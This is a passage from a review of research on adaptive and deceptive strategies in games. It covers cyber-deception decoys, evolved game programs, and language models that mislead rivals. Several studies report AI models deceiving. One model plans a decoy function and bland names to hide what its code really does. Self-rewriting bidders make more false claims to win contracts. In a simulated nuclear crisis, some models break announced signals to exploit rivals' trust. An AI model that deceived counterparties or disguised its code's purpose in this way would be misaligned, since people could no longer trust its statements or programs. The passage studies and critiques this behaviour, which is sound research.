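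### Decoys on a computer network

A honeypot is a fake machine or service that legitimate users have no reason to touch. An intruder who tries to break into it wastes time and reveals that someone is inside the network. Defenders also plant smaller baits, such as false documents and passwords.

Intruders look for signs that a system is a decoy. Vetterl and Clayton showed in 2018 that small differences in how simple honeypots follow network protocols reveal them. A defender therefore has to decide where to put a decoy, when to activate it and when to replace it.

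A moving target defence changes the real system instead, so what the intruder has learned goes out of date. One such scheme protects a small drone by shuffling its radio channels. It has the same weakness as follow the leader, since an attacker who finds the pattern in the changes can predict the next one.

In *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage*, Yang and Zhu (2025) calculated when a defender should switch from one deception to another. In their model, an intruder moves through five parts of a company network, from the public web server to the site that holds the critical assets. The defender can use no deception, basic deception such as a banner with false information, or more sophisticated deception such as fake data paths. The intruder knows its location but not which option the defender is using, and it revises its belief by Bayes' rule as it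 moves.

The model has two levels. The lower one finds approximate equilibrium strategies for the intruder and the defender while a given deception is active. The upper one works backwards from the last stage and compares the value of keeping the current deception with the value of switching to an unused one. The defender can use each deception only once, because an intruder who has recognised a trick will not fall for it again. The defender can switch at most twice.

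If the intruder stays for 20 stages and the defender cannot switch options, the defender's expected result is negative whichever option it chooses. A single well-timed switch makes the expected result positive. Yang and Zhu liken this to Parrondo's paradox, in which alternating between two losing games can produce a winning strategy.

They also simulated each strategy 200 times against an intruder that stayed for ten stages. A defender that started with no deception and could switch only once did best when it activated the sophisticated deception at stage 1 or 2, and did worse when it waited until stage 3. With two well-timed switches, the defender won every time. Planned switching improved its total reward by at least 40%.

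Some of this advantage follows directly from the assumptions. When the intruder has prepared for the active option and the defender has not, the intruder's chance of advancing is 80% without deception, 70% with basic deception and 60% with sophisticated deception. Yang and Zhu chose these figures themselves, although experiments with human attackers inspired the general form. Their planner also counts the defender's reward at each stage only if the intruder is still sufficiently wrong or unsure about which option is active.

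Intruders who reason badly are easier to deceive in this model. Yang and Zhu represented confirmation bias by averaging the intruder's old belief with the one Bayes' rule would give. An intruder who thought a decoy 20% likely, and saw evidence that should raise this to 80%, would move only to 50%. A defender that knew about this bias did better against such an intruder than against an unbiased one. It did better still against an intruder who ignored earlier beliefs and reacted only to the latest evidence.

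The intruder in this model updates its beliefs but does not learn new strategies from experience. The defender recalculates its plan during the intrusion but, like Ataraxos, does not rewrite its tactics.

### Honey drones

A defender that uses reinforcement learning does not need an explicit model of how its actions will affect the network. Its designers specify what it observes (the state), the actions it can take and the reward.

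*Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a simulated surveillance flight. Fifteen mission drones scan an area of 750 by 750 metres, divided into 25 cells. An attacker on the ground tries to disable them with a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a drone with traffic. The attacker prefers drones with strong radio signals because it can reach them more reliably and with less power.

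Five honey drones exploit this preference. They transmit more strongly than the mission drones and run vulnerable software with open ports, the numbered channels through which programs communicate. When the attacker attacks one, the honey drone reports which port the attacker used, and the lead drone changes the ports on the mission drones.

The learning program runs on the lead drone and takes as input the share of the mission completed and a map of the cells scanned so far. It then chooses one of ten signal strengths for the honey drones, with the mission drones set 5 decibels lower. A stronger signal attracts the attacker from further away but uses more battery power. The program's reward is the number of tasks the fleet completes in that round.

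The attacker chooses one of ten bands of signal strength and can attack up to five drones in that band each round. It follows a fixed strategy in some tests and also learns in others, with a reward equal to the number of tasks left unfinished.

Reinforcement learning usually starts with random actions, which a drone fleet under attack cannot afford for long. Wan and colleagues therefore use a hypergame calculation to guide the first choices. For each signal strength, the defender computes

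(1 − g) × value against the attacks it expects + g × value against the worst attack,

where g is its uncertainty about the attacker. The uncertainty is exp(−λn), where n is the number of alerts from the honey drones and λ controls how quickly alerts reduce it. With λ = 0.1, for example, ten alerts would reduce g from 1 to 0.37. The resulting preferences weight the outputs of the neural network at the start, and ordinary reinforcement learning then adjusts them.

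Wan and colleagues ran each scenario 100 times. Their method performed up to twice as well on the mission as defences without honey drones. It completed more than 95% of the mission against the fixed attacker, and less against attackers that planned or learned. One rival defence protected drones by shutting down services when an attack used too many resources. The drones survived, but many hovered over the area without scanning it.

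Honey drones with a fixed signal strength also performed well, so part of the gain came from the decoys themselves, and learning added to it. After about 60 training episodes, the method that combined reinforcement learning with the hypergame calculation generally did best, followed by reinforcement learning alone, the hypergame calculation alone and the fixed signal.

The most damaging attacker relied on the hypergame calculation and did no reinforcement learning. An attacker that learns during the mission is therefore not always the greatest threat to a decoy.

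After training, the combined method strongly favoured a few signal strengths, and policies that did this tended to complete more of the mission. An attacker who studied the favoured strengths over several missions could exploit them. The honey drones also always transmit more strongly than the mission drones, so an attacker who realised this could target the weaker signals. The honey drones still kept their advantage against the learning attackers in the simulation.

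### Learning on a running network

In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained a defender on real software instead of in a simulator. Their test network has eight virtual machines, including public web servers, a database and workstations. The defender's input, updated every five seconds, shows how many alerts each machine has produced, whether it is running, and whether anyone has touched a decoy on it. The input does not show whether an intruder has taken control of a machine.

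The defender can isolate a machine, reboot it, record its activity in more detail, place a decoy or wait. The two decoys are a fake remote-login service with a weak password and a program that seems to offer administrator rights. The defender loses points when the intruder advances and when its own actions interrupt legitimate users. Each episode lasts 100 decisions, or about eight minutes.

Du and Kiekintveld wrote scripts for two kinds of attacker that both check for decoys. The cautious one abandons a machine at the first suspicious sign, while the opportunistic one carries on if the target seems valuable. A decoy can therefore work against the cautious attacker without deceiving it, because the attacker leaves when it recognises the trap, which protects the machine just as well.

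Practice on running machines is slow. Using eight copies of the network, the defender could complete at most about 4,300 episodes in three days. FOE-Dreamer therefore learns a model of how the network behaves and does most of its practice inside that model. In each round, it plays one episode on each copy of the network, fits the model to the recorded data, uses it to simulate what might happen next, and adjusts the policy to do better in those simulations.

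The model is designed to separate the effects of the defender's own actions from ordinary user activity, because an administrator's routine check can look the same as an intruder's network scan. A second component, the opponent model, learns to predict the attacker's next action and target. Du and Kiekintveld supply the correct answers during training, but in use this component has to rely on what the defender can observe.

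They compared FOE-Dreamer with two standard reinforcement-learning methods, Rainbow and IQN, and with three defenders that do not learn. They also removed parts of FOE-Dreamer to see how much each contributed. The table gives the average points lost per episode after three days, so lower numbers are better.

| Defender | Cautious attacker | Opportunistic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | 48 | 38 |
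| Without separating user activity | 62 | 48 |
| Without that separation or the opponent model | 78 | 58 |
| Rainbow | 102 | 76 |
| IQN | 118 | 84 |
| Fixed rules based on expert practice | 138 | 88 |
| Random actions | 152 | 242 |
| No action | 178 | 285 |

FOE-Dreamer lost about half as many points as Rainbow and IQN. The comparison somewhat favours FOE-Dreamer, because the other two methods never received the attacker's true actions during training. But the version of FOE-Dreamer without the opponent model didn't use that information either and still beat both, so much of the improvement seems to come from practising inside a learned model.

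The experiment does not show how much the decoys contributed, because none of the variants removed them from the list of actions. The defender did not always use them well. Against the opportunistic attacker, it sometimes placed both decoys within the first 30 decisions and had none left when the attacker moved to another machine. Against the cautious attacker, it sometimes kept isolating and restoring a machine before it had identified which kind of attacker it faced.

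FOE-Dreamer rewrites its tactics during training, when each round changes the policy's weights. Its opponent model can also update its estimate of the attacker during an episode without further training. A defender that kept training after deployment would continue to rewrite its tactics as real intruders responded to them, but Du and Kiekintveld did not test this.

Like the other two network defenders, FOE-Dreamer learned to use deception that its designers had supplied. They put decoys on its list of actions, and training determined when and where to use them. Such a list also limits what a decoy can imitate, which would matter legally if a defence program could pose as the Red Cross.

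### From simulators to real networks

Most learning defenders train in simulators, where they can practise quickly and their mistakes do little harm. Simulators leave out many things that affect whether a defence works, such as slow logins, actions that only partly succeed and users' irregular habits. In a 2021 test that Du and Kiekintveld cite, policies trained in a simulator called CybORG succeeded only 66% of the time on a matching network of virtual machines.

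Even small differences in timing can change what a defender learns. On Du and Kiekintveld's network, isolating a machine took less than a second, while rebooting one took two to six seconds. The policy learned to choose isolation when either action would work. In a simulator that treated both actions as instantaneous, isolation would have had no speed advantage.

Du and Kiekintveld's network is much simpler than a company's, with only eight machines and scripts that control both the users and the attackers. They leave a trial on a live network to future work, and they exclude attackers that retrain against the defender. Wan and colleagues did include attackers that learn, but only in simulation, and they caution that the strategies their program learned would not transfer directly to real drones. A defender that performs well against two scripted attackers on real software could still fail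 against a person who has worked out how it uses its decoys.

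## Programs that rewrite their strategies between games

FOE-Dreamer improves by adjusting the weights of a neural network. A language model can instead rewrite a program's code and replace a whole tactic in one step. Program evolution repeats this many times, starting with a program that plays a game. Each new version plays against a pool of opponents, and the system keeps the versions that score best. The winner of each round joins the pool, so the next program has to beat it too.

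The language model proposes changes, and the scores determine which ones last, much as payoffs determined which of DeepNash's moves became common. The designers choose the game, the first opponents and the scoring rule, but nobody has to read or approve each new version.

A loop that tests new programs only against the latest winner can return to a strategy it has already replaced. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, if that winner always plays Rock, the loop will find a program that always plays Paper, then one that always plays Scissors, then one that always plays Rock again. If the pool of opponents keeps all three programs, a program with a fixed choice can only break even against it. To do better, a program has to work out which opponent it is facing and respond.

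### Warriors in a shared memory

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs called warriors compete in a circular memory of 8,000 cells. Each cell holds one instruction, and a simulator runs the warriors' instructions in turn. A warrior can write to any cell, so it can overwrite an enemy's code. It wins if it is still running after its enemies have crashed. Some warriors scatter harmful instructions through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for the enemy before attacking.

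In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to rewrite warriors. They gave the model a short manual, the warrior's current code and an instruction to improve the code. They did not give it the results of earlier battles, so the warriors adapted to their opponents through selection rather than through analysis of why they had lost.

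The scoring rule rewards both survival and attack. Each battle is worth one point per warrior. The simulator awards these points at a constant rate over the length of the battle, dividing them equally among the warriors still alive at each moment. In a battle between two warriors, each earns 1 point if both survive to the end. If one dies halfway through, it earns 0.5 and the survivor earns 1.5.

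To preserve variety, the system also groups warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best one in each group. An unusual warrior can therefore survive even if it is weak, and a later rewrite may make it strong. When Kumar and colleagues put all the warriors in a single group, the results were significantly worse.

In the first experiment, the loop ran one round of 1,000 rewriting steps against each of 294 warriors written by people. Of these human warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average. The evolved warriors were specialists, so a player with the whole collection would still need to know the opponent in advance to pick the right one. Evolution still helped a lot, since a warrior that the model wrote in one attempt beat only 1.7% of the human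 warriors on average.

Kumar and colleagues then ran the loop for many rounds from 96 different starting warriors, evolving each new champion against earlier ones. Over the rounds, the champions beat or tied a growing share of 317 human warriors, and one of the best beat 80% of them. Having to beat a changing set of opponents pushed the programs to become versatile, even though nobody had asked for programs that could handle unfamiliar enemies.

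Champions from separate runs also came to perform more alike against the human warriors, though their code remained as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to species that evolved eyes independently. The effect is weak. It appears only in statistics across many runs, and at the observed pace full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Even so, it means two programs can fight in similar ways without sharing much code, so software that recognises a program by its code could miss the resemblance.

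Some champions still formed rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These cycles fell by 77% when each new warrior had to face as many as ten earlier champions instead of only the latest. Competing against more past opponents therefore made it much harder to win by countering only the last strategy.

### Capture the flag

In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of loop on maritime capture-the-flag strategies of 500 to 1,700 lines, much longer than Core War programs, which can have at most 100 instructions. Two teams of three agents play ten-minute games on a field of 160 by 80 metres. An agent scores by taking the enemy's flag and carrying it back to a corner on its own side, while defenders try to tag it.

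The team first tried reinforcement learning, but the trained policies failed to beat handwritten strategies. So it started from four handwritten strategies and had a language model improve them. The team's system, FAMOU, gives the model the current code and its results against each opponent, and the model returns a complete new file. The results show which opponents the code does poorly against, information that the model in the Core War experiment didn't have.

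FAMOU changes the test as the strategies improve. Each new champion joins the pool of opponents with a high weight in the score, so later candidates must beat both it and the original opponents. FAMOU also finds the opponent that the champion beats least often and doubles that opponent's weight, so a candidate can gain most by fixing the champion's worst weakness. If five opponents each count for 20% of the score, the hardest one rises to 40% and the other four fall to 15% each.

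In early trials, results from three games per opponent had almost no relation to results from 20 to 40 games (rank correlation 0.11). FAMOU therefore uses three games for a rough ranking, then has promising candidates play 20 games against each opponent.

Li and colleagues compared FAMOU with two other program-evolution systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, both of which kept their opponents fixed. All three ran for 400 rounds of rewriting with the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The final test used five opponents from the original pool and five that no system had played against during evolution.

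| System | Win rate against familiar opponents | Win rate against unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| OpenEvolve | 68.8% | 31.2% |

ShinkaEvolve did slightly better than FAMOU against familiar opponents but far worse against unseen ones. Like the single-round warriors in Core War, its strategies were fitted too closely to the opponents used to develop them. FAMOU also came first against unseen opponents when all three systems used a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, scoring 53.0% compared with 33.5% and 26.2% for the other two.

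The comparison gave each system the same number of rounds, but FAMOU used more computing time to play extra games. It is also unclear which part of FAMOU helped most. Li and colleagues removed one feature at a time and measured a score that combines wins and winning margins. The score fell from 0.521 to 0.450 without the champions in the pool, to 0.424 without the extra weight on the hardest opponent, and to 0.385 without the longer tests. They ran each reduced version only once, and only the last drop was statistically significant, so the evidence is stronger for the longer tests than for including champions in the pool.

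The evolved strategy also placed first in the hardware round-robin and third in simulation at the 2026 capture-the-flag competition of AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. The language model had added tactics that none of the four original strategies contained. One tactic simulates the next 1.5 seconds for each of 23 possible headings. Another predicts the path of a manoeuvring enemy to intercept it.

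Neither experiment measured deception. They show that programs can adapt to their opponents, which may not involve misleading anyone. A Core War warrior might leave false targets for an enemy that searches the memory, but Kumar and colleagues did not check for this. For capture-the-flag, Li and colleagues suggested in their instructions to the language model that one agent draw defenders away while another takes the flag. If an evolved strategy used this feint, it would be hard to say that the loop had invented it.

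### When each side can read the other's code

In an open-source game, players submit programs and can read each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) used this setting to look for deception between copies of the language model Kimi-K2. Each match had ten stages. Before each new stage, both players read the code the other had used in the previous one, wrote a plan in plain English and turned it into a new program. The programs could also read each other's current code while they played.

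The players met in two games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid that contains one red and one blue coin. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Neither game is zero-sum, so both players can do well by cooperating.

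Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave each player one of three goals. Some players only had to maximise their score. Others had to maximise it while cooperating as much as possible, without manipulating or deceiving the opponent. The rest could mislead the opponent whenever it helped, including through the way their code looked.

A different language model, GPT-4o, then labelled each new program. It could mark a program as a feint if the code seemed designed mainly to mislead, for example through comments that did not match what the code did. This definition is broader than the usual military one. Only the players allowed to deceive produced feints to any significant extent, and they did not substantially outscore their opponents.

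Late in one Coin Game match, a player worked out that its opponent always chose coins by the same simple rule. It planned to simulate the opponent's reply to each of its own possible moves and choose the move with the best result. To hide this, it planned to include a decoy function that looked like an ordinary simple strategy but never affected the real choice. It also instructed the programmer to keep words such as "simulation" out of the code.

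The finished program simulated the opponent's reply but did not contain the decoy function. It also lacked the planned misleading comment, because the instructions for writing code ruled out comments. The program kept only some bland names from the planned disguise.

GPT-4o saw both the plan and the code, while the opponent saw only the code. GPT-4o's labels may therefore partly reflect the player's stated plan. A better test of deception would be to show the opponent the program, have it predict what the program will do, and compare that prediction with what the program does.

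Even a well-executed disguise of this kind might not have worked. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner separately tested whether language models could read the code of 239 prisoner's dilemma programs and identify those that would always cooperate with a cooperative opponent. Kimi-K2 was right 86.7% of the time when it reasoned step by step. Replacing the names in the code with meaningless ones lowered its accuracy only to 83.0%. The model did not depend on names to understand a program, though misleading names may reduce accuracy more than meaningless ones.

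The players responded to each other. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of revisions as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The rest copied it, defended against it, or were designed to exploit it or mislead the opponent. The programs read the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that, when the language model could study that code between stages and build the response into the next program.

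Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used an equation of the same form as DeepNash's learning rule to estimate which type of player would spread if successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, players that only maximised their score displaced both the cooperative and the deceptive ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators was stable, and so was a population of deceivers. Permission to deceive was therefore not a reliable advantage, though it was not always a handicap.

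### Lies that nobody can check

Deception looks more profitable in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), where language models compete for contracts from a client. Each bidder has a private profile of its abilities, costs and deadlines. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. After a session, a bidder reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions. The instructions are text rather than code, but like code, they guide how the bidder acts next time.

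In the setting that did not mention deception, six models won 2% to 10% of contracts before rewriting and 20% to 48% afterwards. All six also made false claims in a larger share of their turns after rewriting. GPT-5's share rose from 64% to 78%, while its win rate rose from 6% to 48%.

Before any rewriting, the bidders made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions, so rewriting increased deception that was already common. Ying and colleagues allowed only one rewriting step, which is too few to support their claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy.

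The rise in both lies and wins also does not prove that the lies caused the wins. Bidders that rewrote their instructions with honesty as a goal could win too, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract this way. Yet some of these bidders made more false claims per session than bidders without that goal, although a smaller share of their turns contained false claims. Either the advice to be honest did not work well, or GPT-4o, which also acted as the lie detector, counted some sales talk as lies, though Ying and colleagues found that its judgments agreed closely with people's.

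The bidding contest and the open-source games differ in ways that could explain their results. The client could not see the bidders' profiles, and a bidder that won with a false promise never had to keep it. The players in the open-source games could read each other's programs and met again at the next stage. The bids resemble the free messages in Crawford's models, which should lose their effect once the receiver expects lies. But only the bidders rewrote their instructions, and the client did not learn to distrust the bidders.

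### Bluffs written into code

A program can also bluff because a calculation shows that bluffing will improve its results. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for a small, six-card version of poker. Their loop keeps every past program and calculates an equilibrium mix of them. It then prompts a language model to write a program that does as well as possible against that mix. An old program can drop out of the mix once it no longer poses a threat, so the loop concentrates on those that still do.

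The best poker program estimates how often its opponent folds, meaning gives up the hand. It then values a raise at

f × pot + (1 − f) × expected result if the opponent calls,

where f is the estimated chance of a fold. Suppose the pot holds 4 chips and the program expects to lose 3 if the opponent calls. The raise is better than giving up the hand if 4f is greater than 3(1 − f), which means that the opponent must fold more than 43% of the time. With a weak hand, such a raise is a bluff.

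Against an opponent that always calls, the program stops bluffing and raises only with strong hands. Against one that folds whenever it can, the program raises with any hand. Raising with any hand hardly counts as deception here, though it looks like constant bluffing, because the opponent doesn't fold out of a false belief and would fold even if it could see the program's cards. The same tactic does deceive a player who folds because it thinks the program has a strong hand.

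The tactic is written in readable code, so a person can find the condition that makes the program bluff. That would be much harder with DeepNash's neural network. During a 100-hand match, the poker program updates its model of the opponent but not its code.

Adapting to opponents can earn more than playing an equilibrium strategy. Programs from the strongest version of the loop won an average of 110 chips per match against the opponent that always calls, while a near-equilibrium strategy won 62. Against the near-equilibrium strategy itself, the programs lost about 4 chips per match. Hennes and colleagues found something similar in repeated rock-paper-scissors. Their best program combines 32 ways of predicting the opponent's moves. It also estimates how the opponent is predicting its moves, and plays to beat the move the opponent would choose based on that prediction.

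### How well language models learn from defeat

Despite FAMOU's success, two broader sets of tests show that a language model is far from certain to improve when given only a record of its defeats.

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) ran 1,680 tournaments between eight language models in six games, including poker, tank combat and Core War. Over 15 rounds, each model could edit its program, watch it compete and edit it again. The models chose what to test and which records to read.

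Even the top-ranked model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, won less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss, compared with 71% of rounds overall. After five losses in a row, it won less than 15% of the time. Some of this drop is expected, because a model is more likely to lose to a strong opponent and then faces the same opponent again. But the models also made avoidable mistakes by inventing reasons for their defeats and changing their code without testing whether the changes helped.

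Access to the opponent's code made little difference in a Core War test among three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at the code in 99.3% of rounds, and its win rate fell by 1.8 percentage points, while GPT-5 looked in only 12.8% of rounds, and its win rate rose by 7.8 points. A model can read its opponent's code without finding a weakness in it, which may also help explain why reading code did not decide the open-source games.

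Yang and colleagues also had models climb two ladders of programs written by people. GPT-5 mini got furthest, beating the 57th of 58 programs in one game and the 260th of 264 in Core War, but no model completed either ladder. The models date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how far current models would get.

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CATArena*, let coding agents see all their rivals' code and match records. An agent's skill in the first round was only weakly related to how much it improved later. Performance often went up and down, as agents dropped good strategies for worse ones. In chess, most agents got worse over the rounds.

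Some agents copied a rival almost completely, while others barely changed a losing program. Seeing more information about opponents did not help every agent. In Gomoku, a game in which players try to place five stones in a row, the agent based on Gemini did much better in the second round when it saw only its own results than when it also saw its rivals' code, while the agent based on Claude did better with the rivals' code. Fu and colleagues ran the main experiment only once for each group of agents, so the results for any one model may be partly due to chance.

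### The break between matches

In all of these experiments, the systems wrote and installed new strategies only between matches. Core War warriors can alter their own instructions during a battle, but only as their starting code directs, and the evolutionary loop changes that code only after the battle.

The time required varies widely. A CodeClash tournament took 75 minutes on average, or about five minutes for each round of editing and play. For FAMOU, Li and colleagues made more than 30,000 calls to language models, and each full test of a strategy took about ten hours, mostly because the simulated games were slow.

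A network defender may have five minutes or ten hours between two attacks, but a missile defence system could not pause for that long during an attack. The loop also needs opponents to practise against. The researchers could run the opposing programs as often as they liked in the experiments, but a defender in a real conflict would seldom have the enemy's program and would have to infer its strategy from its behaviour. A recording of the last attack is a weak substitute, because the recorded attacker cannot respond to the new defence.

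## Language models that signal one thing and do another in simulated crises

A language model can also change tactics during a contest without rewriting any code, because its prompt can include a record of the opponent's actions so far. Poker programs have long bluffed through their bets, and in 2022 CICERO negotiated in ordinary language while playing the board game Diplomacy, but each was built for a single game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had general-purpose models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers.

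The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, loosely resemble the Cold War superpowers. Alpha has better technology and more nuclear warheads, while Beta has a much larger army.

On each turn, a leader chooses one of 30 actions. The models receive only descriptions of the actions, but each action also has a number. Complete surrender is −95, a return to the starting positions is 0, and all-out conventional war is 100. A limited nuclear strike is 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres is 1000. The side that takes the more forceful action gains territory, and a lead of five points wins the game outright.

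Each turn has three phases. The model first reflects on the situation, including how far it can trust the rival and how accurate its own forecasts have been. It then forecasts the rival's next action. Finally, it publicly signals its intended action and privately chooses an action, which may differ from the signal. The prompt lists the rival's signals and actions from the last five turns. If the rival took nuclear action far beyond its signal, that breach stays in the prompt for longer and gradually fades.

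The weights stay fixed throughout, so a model that becomes more aggressive after reading this record adapts without rewriting its tactics.

### What the gap measures

The gap is the action's number minus the signal's number. Payne counted a difference of less than 50 points as a match. A large positive gap means the model did more than it had announced, and a large negative gap means it did less.

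| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 18% | 11% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 10% | 15% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 24% | 26% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

The wins exclude games in which a model played itself. Overall, signals matched actions about 70% of the time.

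How often Claude's actions matched its signals depended on the stakes. Its actions below 200 matched the signal 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, 70% of its actions went further than the signal, and above 500, 60% did. Payne interprets this as a strategy of earning trust when little is at stake and exploiting it later.

The scale accounts for some of the contrast. Most conventional actions are ten points apart, so a leader that signals limited sanctions (20) and then orders artillery fire and air strikes (60) still counts as matching its signal. Most nuclear actions are 75 to 150 points apart, so a difference of one step usually counts as a mismatch. Sorting the turns by action also affects the result, because an extreme action has more room to exceed its signal than a mild one. Sorting by signal and counting steps instead of points would test more fairly whether Claude became less reliable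 as the stakes rose.

Both sides choose before seeing the other's choice, and the rival sees a signal only on the next turn, together with the action it was supposed to announce. A false signal therefore cannot mislead the rival about that action and can only affect what the rival expects later. Payne elsewhere calls signals a channel of communication within the turn, but his description of the decision process rules this out.

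So the gap measures broken announcements, which count as deception only if the rival came to expect the wrong move. The models' forecasts provide evidence of whether that happened. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the rival's actual move 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. Forecasts were at least 200 points too low in only 6%, 11% and 8% of cases respectively, but a single error of that size could decide a game.

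### How restraint became an asset

GPT-5.2 rarely deceived anyone in the games without a deadline. It signalled restraint and acted with restraint, with an average action of 78, compared with 187 for Claude and 183 for Gemini. Its rivals learned that they could safely go further than it would, and it lost all four games. In the games with deadlines, its average action rose to 200 and it won six of eight.

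The models based their forecasts partly on their rivals' past behavior, so a long run of restrained turns made a sudden attack hard to foresee. In a contest over mineral deposits that ended on turn 15, Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would keep fighting a conventional war, noting that its actions had matched its signals for five turns. On the last turn, GPT-5.2 launched a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was about one point of territory short of outright victory with one turn left. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, which Claude interpreted as a sign of weakness, and Claude predicted a nuclear test as a demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy major cities, and won.

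This resembles the deceivers that exploited learners that count past moves, but GPT-5.2 may not have planned it. It was just as restrained in the open-ended games, where restraint led only to defeat. This suggests its restraint was not meant to mislead, so its early turns would probably not meet Ward and colleagues' definition of intentional deception. Payne also leaves open whether GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation on purpose. Even so, its rival formed a false expectation and GPT-5.2 gained from it.

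Claude's reasoning gives better evidence of intent. In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account of the study, Claude predicts that its rival will expect more restraint because of Claude's earlier responses, then writes that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation". The rival's false expectation came from Claude's past actions, since the rival could not see that turn's signal in time.

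Such statements do not prove what caused the choice. The models wrote their reflection and forecast first, and both were part of the prompt for the decision. But they wrote their justification in the same step as the choice, so it could be a rationalisation. An experimenter could test the forecast's influence by substituting a different one and checking whether the action changed.

### The strike that an accident enlarged

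The most dramatic reversal came in Regime Survival, a game limited to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 had often signalled more aggressive action than it took. On turn 18, it signalled a nuclear threat (level 350) but carried out a conventional assault (level 80). Gemini noted this pattern and predicted that GPT-5.2 would next order an all-out conventional attack (level 100).

On turn 19, GPT-5.2 both signalled and chose 725, a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes. It described them as "strictly limited" to military targets in the disputed territory. The simulation's accident rule then raised the action by three steps to 1000, a full strategic nuclear attack. Payne lists the turn as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1000, and he writes in two footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose 1000, although he explains elsewhere that it did not.

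By the study's measure, GPT-5.2's choice on that turn was honest. Gemini's forecast was still badly wrong, at 625 points too low even before the accident. The rule also caused GPT-5.2's other all-out attack, in a different game, by raising a final nuclear warning (950) by one step. Only Gemini deliberately chose an all-out attack (1000), and it did so once.

The accident rule gives any action at 125 or above a 5% to 15% chance of rising by one to three steps, and it never lowers an action. Only the side that suffers the accident knows about it. Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its rival that one had been unintended.

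*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the study's totals for each model's actions include these accidents. The same problem may affect the gap between what the models announced and what they did. If the overall figures treat accidents as the list for turn 19 does, some of the broken announcements at nuclear levels were not the models' choices. Accidents account for about 7% of all actions, and they fall in the range where Claude seemed least reliable.

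Some press coverage made the confusion worse. *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* (Jacobs) describes the accidents as cases in which the models chose to go beyond what their own reasoning supported.

### How much the set-up explains

Payne acknowledges that twenty-one games is a small sample. GPT-5.2's rise from winning 0% of open-ended games to 75% of those with deadlines rests on twelve games. If its six wins had been distributed at random among them, a split this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The change in its behaviour is harder to attribute to chance. Including the game against itself, GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear strikes in one of five open-ended games and all eight with deadlines, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

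The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, which may explain the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour instead. The briefing for Regime Survival stated that "all options must be considered" if the alternative was national destruction, and another scenario's briefing stated that success required decisive nuclear action. No open-ended scenario contained such advice. But the contest over minerals had a deadline and did not mention nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.2 still used them in both of its games there. In one, it wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". This suggests that the deadlines did matter, though a proper test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

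The simulation also presented deception as a normal option by asking for a signal and then for an action that could differ from it. Payne calls the deception spontaneous, which is too strong when the instructions offer the choice. He told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that he was surprised by how easily the models grasped deception's potential. The format cannot explain why Gemini broke its announcements twice as often as GPT-5.2 under the same instructions. In the open-source games described earlier, players without permission to deceive seldom wrote feints, so a version of the crisis game that asks for honest signals would be a useful comparison.

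Role-play explains part of the models' language. The briefing describes Beta's leader as unpredictable and cunning, with a style that is "intuitive with bravado", a phrase Gemini repeated when explaining its strategy. A copy of Claude playing Beta wrote about its unpredictable reputation on the first turn, before it had acted. Payne answers that every model played both leaders and kept its distinctive pattern. GPT-5.2, for instance, never described unpredictability as a strategy, while Gemini did so on 29% of turns. The models evidently responded differently to the same role, but their behaviour without such a role remains unknown.

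No model chose any of the eight concessions, which range from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest option they chose was a return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times, in 7% of their decisions. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have made giving way harder to learn than escalating. A simpler explanation is that the rules give a player trying to win little reason to concede, because the more forceful side gains territory, territory decides the winner, and a leader gets no credit for saving lives or avoiding a war.

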